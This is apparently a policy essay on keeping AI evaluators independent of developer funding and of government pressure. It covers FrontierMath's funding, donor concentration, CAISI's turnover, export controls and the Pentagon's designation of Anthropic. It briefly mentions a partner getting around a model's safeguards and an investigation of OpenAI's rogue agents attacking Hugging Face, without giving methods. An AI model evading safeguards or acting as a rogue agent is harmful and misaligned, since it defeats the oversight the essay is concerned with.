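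Sponsorship seems to matter most where the evidence leaves room for judgement. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* compares economic studies of statins, a class of cholesterol-lowering drugs. None of the 54 industry-sponsored studies reached a neutral or unfavourable conclusion, but 13 of the 35 others did. Almost all of the difference came from studies of people who did not yet have heart disease. For patients who already had it, 14 of the 16 studies without industry sponsorship also favoured statins, so a sponsor had little to gain from bias. AI evaluators must often judge how dangerous an ambiguous result is, which gives a sponsor's interests more room to influence their conclusions.

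Adding other funders may help a little. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 92% of trials with only industry funding favoured the sponsor, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding. A review of 67 infant formula trials, *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes*, found no significant link between funding source and results, but only 11 of the trials declared non-industry funding, so the review could easily have missed a moderate effect.

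None of this research can show how often funding changes the results of AI evaluations today. Abdalla and Abdalla counted ties but did not compare the conclusions of professors with and without them. The Cochrane reviewers compared conclusions, but they studied drug trials, which have agreed methods and test products that do not change every few months as AI models do. To measure the effect in AI, researchers would need many evaluations of the same models by groups with and without developers' money, and would need to know who paid for each one.

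### Epoch AI and FrontierMath

OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems in FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark on which its o3 model set a record in December 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a "holdout" set of 50 problems that Epoch was still completing after OpenAI announced its score. Epoch may test any company's model and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems, so another evaluator can't repeat Epoch's tests unless OpenAI agrees.

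| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Epoch announced the benchmark without naming OpenAI. It had asked for permission to do so but had not received it. |
| December 2024 | OpenAI gave permission shortly before it presented o3. Epoch disclosed the funding, but not who owned the problems or could see them. |
| January 2025 | An Epoch contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that contributors had not known about OpenAI. Epoch apologised and explained the terms. |

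Epoch at first emphasised that its contract had limited what it could say, according to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. It later conceded that the contract did allow it to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying for their work. The Decoder reported that the mathematicians had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and that most believed only Epoch would use the problems.

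Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they started work, and to disclose sponsors publicly without being asked. These changes address the secrecy but not OpenAI's ownership of the problems. OpenAI also commissioned another, harder set.

A model that can solve 25% of such problems would usually score between about 13% and 37% on a holdout set of 50, just by chance. The holdout set could therefore expose a greatly inflated score, but not a small advantage from having seen similar problems.

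Epoch approached several possible funders before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, so refusing OpenAI's money might have meant a smaller benchmark or none. Epoch still accepts money from large AI developers, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026).

### Dependence on a few donors

Philanthropy is the main alternative to company money, but much of it comes from very few people. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has given away about $7 billion to all causes. Most of it came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, according to Smith's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026). Coefficient expects to give $2 billion in 2026, about half of it to global health charities. It has acknowledged that it provides "a concentrated share"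 of philanthropic funding for AI safety, and has urged other donors to correct its blind spots. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* says it more than doubled the money it directed from donors other than the couple's foundation, to over $200 million.

Coefficient has personal and financial ties to developers. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was a little-known non-profit, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz* reports that Moskovitz and Tuna moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a non-profit vehicle in 2025. If so, they can no longer profit personally from that stake, but their giving budget still depends partly on Anthropic's value.

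These ties could make a grantee too harsh on Anthropic's rivals as well as too lenient on Anthropic. In November 2025 Coefficient awarded $36.6 million to Redwood Research, which later helped METR investigate OpenAI. Any grantee that hopes for another grant has a reason to please its donor, and OpenAI could use the connection to cast doubt on a critical report. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". The grant also came eight months before the attack on Hugging Face, so it was not a reward for the findings.

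Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires staff who recommend grants to list their relevant relationships and financial interests at least once a year. Coefficient's lawyers can ask for an independent reviewer or take the person off the grant. Staff may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list. The public summary of the policy does not mention the interests of Coefficient's donors, who could influence far more money than its staff.

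Much more money may soon come from people who own shares in developers. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In March 2026 Transformer estimated the pledges at $37.8 billion, with the company valued at $380 billion. At a valuation of $900 billion, the pledges would be worth about $90 billion if the founders kept the same stakes. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates the charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees at about $370 billion. Spending 10% of that a year would provide $37 billion for all causes.

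TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* warns that the budget for scrutiny would then shrink whenever AI companies lost value. That is a danger for any group that depends on renewing short-term grants, but the total would probably still be large enough. If AI companies lost half their value and donors spent 1% of the remaining $18.5 billion a year on outside oversight, that would be $185 million a year, more than twice the $71 million that METR has raised.

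Which organisations receive the money may matter more. Karnofsky has written that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the kinds of non-profits that might review the company. These employees may sincerely prefer to fund groups that make AI development safer rather than groups that want to stop it. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, accuses Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation in order to serve Anthropic's interests. Coefficient may just think her strategy is wrong, but if most large donors agree, groups like hers will struggle to raise money whatever the motive.

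Recipients also differ in which donations they accept. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer and receives money from Coefficient, refuses personal donations from employees of frontier developers. In March 2026 Transformer found no published policy on such donations at the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, three AI safety non-profits.

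### What the safeguards cost

| Safeguard | Cost | Funding so far |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing corporate money | Lost grants, free credits and some partnerships | Enough for well-known groups such as METR |
| A cap on each donor's share | Four dollars from others for every dollar from a donor at a 20% cap | GiveWell has one, but for operating costs only |
| An endowment | About $250m for a yearly budget of $10m | Redwood's whole grant would yield only $1.5m a year |
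| Multi-year unrestricted grants | The donor gives up control | Redwood's grant is large, but for particular topics |
| Published agreements | Some staff time, and perhaps a lost sponsor | Needs very little |
| Public computing | Hardware, staff and access to models | Small compared with what developers spend |

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, takes no money from for-profit organisations and refuses any other funding that it believes might compromise its independence. Its money comes from non-profit foundations and individuals, so it still has to judge whether to accept donations from someone who works for a developer or owns shares in one. Refusing money is easiest for an organisation that already has other donors, because a new group that turns down its only offer may not survive.

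GiveWell, which recommends charities, lets Coefficient and Good Ventures (Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation) cover at most 20% of its operating expenses (GiveWell, 2017). The cap does not apply to donations to the charities GiveWell recommends, which in 2026 include about $1 billion from Coefficient. Few AI groups could meet even this limited rule. To keep Coefficient's $36.6 million below 20% of its income, Redwood would have to raise about $146 million from others over the same period. A strict cap would therefore force most groups to shrink, but they could instead lower the limit gradually as they found more donors.

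An endowment would protect an organisation from its donors once they had paid. At a yearly payout of 4%, 20 organisations with annual budgets of $10 million each would need $5 billion in total, or about 1.4% of the wealth that Ransohoff estimates. The organisations would have to sell any AI shares they received, or they would have a stake in the companies they watched. An endowment can keep a bad organisation going for decades, so donors might prefer one that runs out after 15 or 20 years.

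Multi-year grants cost donors less than an endowment and let them reconsider sooner. An organisation with five equal grants, one of which ends each year, would lose a fifth of its income if one donor left. The grants should be unrestricted, because a donor that pays only for particular projects still chooses the research questions. Donors should pay early, because a promised grant may never arrive. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, non-profits that had relied on its founder's charitable fund lost grants he had promised them.

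Research groups can publish their agreements with sponsors at almost no cost, and doing so would have prevented much of the damage at Epoch. They should disclose how much the sponsor pays, who owns the data, who can see it and who can stop publication. Disclosure doesn't make a group less dependent on its sponsor, but it lets readers judge how dependent it is.

### Public computing

California's SB 53 would create CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research, only if the legislature funds it. The law describes a consortium of 14 researchers, union representatives, public-interest advocates and technical experts to plan it, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The state then left CalCompute out of its budget. An independent community group formed a consortium itself, with a state agency's approval, and expects to report by 1 January 2027, according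 to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026).

CalCompute, California's proposed computing cluster, is still a plan. The state's experts want it to help independent researchers test advanced models, and propose to fund it with a surcharge on audit fees. SB 53 also lets the University of California accept private donations for the cluster if the university hosts it. Unless the state restricts such gifts, AI companies could become major donors to a project meant to reduce dependence on them.

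The National Science Foundation (NSF), a US federal agency that funds research, launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024 to give researchers computing power, data and models. The pilot has supported more than 800 projects with help from over 25 private partners (MeriTalk, *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*). These partners include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft (Kelley, 2026, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*). Researchers who apply through NAIRR don't have to ask a developer for help, but the companies can still decide how much to contribute.

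In September 2026 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a permanent operations centre for the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) at the San Diego Supercomputer Center. The award is worth up to $35 million over five years and does not pay for research or new hardware, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. A separate $100 million programme will support up to ten regional centres. NSF will pay mainly for coordination and training, and universities, states, companies and philanthropists will supply the computing. A bill to establish NAIRR in law is still before Congress. Ellen Zegura, a senior NSF official, expects the agency to be "priced out" of the most powerful computing, according to FedScoop's *NSF's AI agenda*.

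Public programmes can be useful without matching developers' spending, because testing a model takes far less computing than training one. METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 of model credits. At that rate, $40 million a year would cover the credits for about 100 such investigations.

A public cluster can run only models whose weights researchers can obtain. It suits work on downloadable Chinese models, for instance, or developing new testing methods. The strongest American models run on computers that their developers control, so researchers need the developers' permission as well as money to study them. A public programme could buy access in bulk and let an independent panel distribute it, so that developers would not choose who got access. Its contracts with developers would also need a safe harbour for the researchers.

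## Keeping oversight from being controlled by one government

Public money, licences and legal duties make overseers less dependent on developers, but they also give governments ways to influence oversight. A minister who dislikes an institute's finding may be able to replace its head, cut its budget or keep its next report secret.

The United States government used each of the main levers in 2026. It had plausible security reasons for some of these actions, so they show what it could do but don't establish its motives.

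| Lever | How a government can use it | US example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments | Remove a head it distrusts, or leave the post empty | The federal testing centre lost two directors in about three months |
| Budgets | Keep a body too small to do its job | The centre received $10m for the third year running |
| Classified criteria | Approve or delay a model without explaining why | A security agency decides in secret which models need special attention |
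| Licences | Stop a company from offering a model | An export order took two Anthropic models offline for almost three weeks |
| Procurement | Cut a company off from public contracts | The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk |

### Turnover and silence at the US testing centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US Commerce Department. In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to lead CAISI, but replaced him within days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic, a company it was in a public dispute with.

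There are good reasons not to let a recent Anthropic employee direct tests of Anthropic's models, but a government concerned about this could publish a cooling-off rule and apply it to every candidate. Without such a rule, outsiders can't tell whether officials were preventing a conflict of interest or retaliating, and future directors may conclude they must stay on good terms with the White House.

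Burns's successor, Chris Fall, left in July. The director of NIST, CAISI's parent institute, took over as acting head, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026).

CAISI had also stopped publishing by then. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some of them of unreleased models. In June, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told it to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out a new executive order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal story, adds that the White House had made CAISI take down an announcement of its work with Google, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI lobbied to preserve CAISI's role, perhaps out of respect for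 its testers, but a company's support doesn't prove that its overseer is independent.

Reports conflict on whether CAISI also had to stop testing. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a June essay by a former White House staff member, refers to reports that CAISI's staff spent much of the spring under a stop-work order and could not contact other agencies. The Journal's sources said CAISI was still evaluating models internally and coordinating with other agencies. The two accounts may describe different weeks.

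By November the government had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The center still had no permanent head and was not publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others think closeness to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Both could happen, but informal reporting is a particular problem because it may leave no record of who asked for a change to the findings.

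A House bill would establish CAISI in law and double its budget to $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will eventually need closer to $100 million, but withdrew an amendment for that amount, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

### Secret tests and restricted releases

President Trump signed the executive order behind the halt in publication, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It requires several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release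 it to other trusted partners, which the government helps to choose.

The agencies finished the detailed framework by the start of August. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a government briefing that month, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. The framework was still secret in September. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the companies nor the government had to publish results or disclose which companies had taken part.

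The order states that its section on testing does not authorise compulsory licensing, but the government has other ways to restrict access to AI models. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter that required US permission before any foreign national, anywhere, could use its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic eased officials' concerns about people getting around the models' safeguards, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*.

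The government had a serious concern because a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how severe the flaw was. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that neither side detailed the technical changes that led to the reversal. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, a process that sounds like licensing.

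Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* describes Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, which lists the company's promises to look for security risks, work with the government on standards and releases for future models, and report malicious activity. The promises are reasonable but too general to show another developer what it must do to get a model approved.

OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners the administration had approved. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers". Hyperdimensional calls the result a de facto licensing system whose requirements nobody knows, including the administration. The essay, which carries a disclaimer that it does not represent OpenAI's views, also accepts that the government's security concerns were legitimate.

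The June order could also have shut out other governments. It reportedly applied to every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, so testers at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) would have needed the US government's permission too, regardless of their agreement with Anthropic.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how a government can use its buying power against a company that insists on safety limits, although Anthropic is a developer rather than an overseer. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic's Claude models to be available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but still refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

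According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree to supply its models without restrictions. If it did not agree, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which treated the company as a danger to national security. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply the models, which treated the company as essential to national security.

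On the day of the deadline, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could not do business with the company. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. appeals court, 25 September |
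|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement statute, section 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Whose conduct counts as a risk | An "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Does it require hostile intent? | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
| Was the government retaliating for speech? | Yes | No, the cause was a contract dispute |
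| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

The government first argued that Anthropic might interfere with its models after the military had started using them, but later gave up the claim that Anthropic had such access. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the appeals court found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the models and could in theory push updates. The military has a real concern, because people could die if a tool refuses an order during an operation. The California court accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but objected to the much broader penalties, which the government had justified in a four-page memorandum.

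The two courts can both be right about the meaning of "supply-chain risk" because the laws use different words. Their conclusions about retaliation are harder to reconcile. The California court was also judging the wider ban on business with Anthropic, and it relied on officials' complaints about the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The appeals court noted that the Pentagon had kept doing business with Anthropic during the company's years of public advocacy for AI safety.

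Karen Henderson, the appeals court's dissenting judge, warned that the government could now designate any contractor for enforcing lawful restrictions that the government disliked, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The California injunction stands, but the designation under the other law remains in force. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

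Auditors that also sell to the government have reason to worry about this precedent. An evaluator's monitoring software might block an AI agent's actions or receive automatic updates, which could count as "manipulation" on the majority's reading. Large consulting firms such as Accenture have federal contracts that may be worth more to them than any audit. In the softening condition, V would then include the auditor's government business, which could be at risk if a report embarrassed the government.

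Emil Michael, the official who wrote the Pentagon's memorandum, has since gained a wider role. In October Trump made him one of the leaders of a new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy and reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

### Who can dismiss the overseers

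Britain, the United States and the EU have all placed their main AI testing bodies inside the executive branch.

| | Legal basis | Money | Who appoints and can remove its leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Ministers set it up in 2023, without an Act of its own | A ministry's budget | Ministers for the chair; the ministry for staff, under civil service rules |
| US centre (CAISI, now CAISSI) | The Commerce Department set it up; a House bill would put it in law | Annual budget from Congress | The Commerce Department and, in practice, the White House |
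| EU AI Office | A Commission decision of 2024; the AI Act gives it tasks | EU budget, through the Commission | The Commission, under EU staff rules |
| EU scientific panel | Article 68 of the AI Act and an implementing regulation | The Commission; who pays for computing is unsettled | The Commission selects the experts |

None of the three institutes has a head with a legally fixed term and protection from political dismissal. Britain's institute has recently published more than its American counterpart, but the difference depends on ministers' choices, which a new government can reverse.

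The EU's scientific panel has the firmest legal basis. Its 60 experts took office on 1 June 2026. TNW reports that at least 80% must come from the EU and closely associated countries, and that no country may have more than three. If the panel finds that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can issue an alert that activates the Commission's powers to investigate. A third of the members, or 20 experts, can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer. Because of the limit of three per country, those 20 must come from at least seven countries.

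These rules protect the panel from any one member state but not from the Commission, which selects the experts and decides what to do with their alerts. The panel would be harder to ignore if it could publish its alerts itself, after removing any sensitive details.

### Protecting leaders and budgets

A fixed term lets the director of an institute publish an awkward finding without being dismissed for it. The law could set a six-year term and allow dismissal only for a stated cause, such as serious misconduct. It should also require a deputy to take over automatically when the director leaves, because a government that cannot dismiss a director can still wait for a resignation and leave the post empty.

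American law limits how far Congress can protect the head of an oversight body from dismissal. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not protect the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which supervises lenders, from dismissal by the president. An institute that only tests and reports has less power than the CFPB, but a court might still reject similar protection for its head.

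The CFPB also shows the limits of funding outside annual budgets. Its money comes from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, so Congress can't threaten to cut it in a yearly vote, but the agency's leaders can still refuse it. The Trump administration declined additional funding and tried to dismiss much of the staff. It argued that the CFPB could not receive money while the Federal Reserve had no "combined earnings", according to Holland & Knight's *D.C. Circuit To Reconsider Injunction Barring CFPB Reductions In Force*. A law could prevent such refusals by making payment automatic, so that no official has to request it.

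### Published criteria and access to the courts

Governments have good reasons to keep some tests secret. A published list of hacking tasks could help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass the tests. But the government could publish the threshold, the deadline for a decision and the grounds for refusal without releasing the test questions. If a model must fail at least, say, 95 out of 100 secret hacking tasks before general release, a developer knows what it has to achieve and can complain if a rival with a worse score gets approval.

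Someone outside the testing agency would still need to check the scores. A small panel of technical experts with security clearance could repeat a sample of the tests and tell legislators whether the agency had treated companies alike. This would provide a check on the government, as long as the agency did not choose the panel.

Courts can enforce published criteria, but they are often slow. The law under which Anthropic lost gives a company 60 days to challenge its exclusion (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic filed its petition on 9 March. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation, calling it "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as MeriTalk reports. The court took another five months to issue its final ruling. The California court was quicker and first ruled for Anthropic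 on 26 March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026).

Anthropic could afford two lawsuits at once, but a small evaluator probably could not. The June executive order also states that it gives nobody rights that a court can enforce. A law on federal testing would therefore need to give both evaluators and developers an appeal that is decided within weeks.

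### How much independence is too much?

An institute that no politician can influence may also go uncorrected when it performs badly. Its experts could block useful models because they are too cautious, or grow too close to the developers they meet every week, and voters can't remove them. According to the Hindustan Times reprint, David Sacks, a White House adviser, warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment whoever was in charge. Elected officials have a right to weigh that delay against the danger the models pose.

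Closer political control doesn't guarantee tougher oversight of the industry. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) objects to a proposed federal review because intelligence officials and industry executives would shape it together. Hatheway would prefer a network of research institutes at universities and non-profits, with their own computing and stable funding. This would spread the power to test models, but the institutes would still depend on others for access to unreleased ones.

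Politicians should decide how much risk the public accepts, what the institute must examine and how much it can spend. They should not choose which results it reports or which company gets a harsher test. A minister could reject the institute's advice, but would have to explain why publicly. If a finding could help attackers, the minister could delay publication for a fixed period, such as 90 days, while companies repaired the weakness. Legislators could question the director at any time and change the institute's duties by passing a law, which is slower and more public than pressuring the director privately.

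### Boards and audits that cross borders

An international body could have a nine-seat board on which no government holds more than one seat. Its largest contributor could still threaten to leave, as in a pooled industry fund, so the body would also need a financial reserve and a limit on each government's share of its funding.

A large membership does not by itself protect the head of an international body from pressure by one government. In 2002 the United States campaigned to remove José Bustani, the first director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The member states dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. A tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful, but he did not return to the post. The law creating an AI body could allow its head to be removed only if an independent panel finds proof of misconduct, so that a powerful member could not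 force a dismissal just by persuading others to abstain.

Governments could also recognise one another's audits without creating a new body. Suppose five governments each required their own yearly audit of each of the same eight developers. That would take 40 audits a year, but the five auditors in the earlier example could manage only ten. If every government accepted the same audit, eight would be enough. Recognition would also protect auditors, because one that lost its licence in one country for political reasons could keep working elsewhere.

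But developers could then seek out the country with the weakest auditors, as banks sought out lenient rating agencies. Governments would need to agree on minimum standards and keep the right to repeat a foreign audit or stop recognising a country's auditors. They would also have to let confidential evidence cross borders, which a security agency might block.

### The International Network and the joint statement

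Governments have so far cooperated mainly on testing methods. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and it has since changed its name and focused on the science of testing. Britain is coordinating its work in 2026.

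UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the members agree evaluators should explain their methods and, in principle, allow others to repeat their tests. The members have not settled how much to share when a method could help someone reproduce a dangerous ability. The US government's classified tests fit poorly with the principle of openness that its representatives helped to agree.

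The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* turns some of this agreement into instructions for third-party evaluators. It covers automated tests that use existing sets of questions, and explains how to choose them, get a model's best performance and check the automatic grading. It doesn't cover trying to break safeguards, measuring how likely a model is to misbehave, interpreting results or most of the problems specific to testing AI agents. An evaluator investigating an incident like the attack on Hugging Face would need other guidance for most of the work.

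Common methods can still make political interference easier to detect. If British and Japanese testers run the same test on the same model and get very different results, each has to explain the difference. But the Network can't make a developer grant access or a member publish its findings. Its guidance also draws heavily on a NIST document, so one member strongly influences the methods the others use.

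A joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations has support from nearly 30 countries, Finland's foreign ministry told Jefferson Public Radio. Such a statement helps identify governments that might act together, though it doesn't create auditors or bind companies. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, suggested that mid-sized countries and California could pool their economic influence to persuade the largest developers to follow its guidelines.

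Countries could start by buying AI models only from developers that accept independent evaluation. A company might give up one small country's contracts, but it would be much less willing to lose contracts with 30 countries. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology thinks an international framework will be very hard to create until the United States has a national one. The June export order supports his view, because Washington can prevent American companies from giving foreign evaluators access even when the companies are willing.

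### Chinese developers

China does not belong to the Network, but outsiders such as METR can still test downloadable Chinese models. CAISI published evaluations of DeepSeek models in September 2025 and May 2026, and the September evaluation reported security weaknesses. Republican senator Ted Budd cited this work in a letter asking the White House to let CAISI publish again (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The halt had therefore deprived the public of a source of information about Chinese models as well as American ones.

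However, CAISI is not a neutral judge of Chinese companies. Budd's letter praised it for comparing Chinese models with American ones and helping businesses avoid "unsafe Chinese platforms", in the context of a fight to maintain American leadership in AI. MeriTalk reports that in July the administration was considering sanctions against Chinese developers it accused of copying American models' abilities. CAISI's findings may be accurate, but readers in other countries have reason to want a second opinion.

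Singapore or Kenya could provide an independent check by repeating tests of American and Chinese models, using the same methods for both, and publishing the results. They would not need permission from Beijing or Washington to test models whose weights can be downloaded. But the weights do not reveal how a Chinese developer trained a model, what its unreleased models can do or how well it protects them. To find out, an auditor would need to work inside the company, with the consent of the company and, in practice, the Chinese state.
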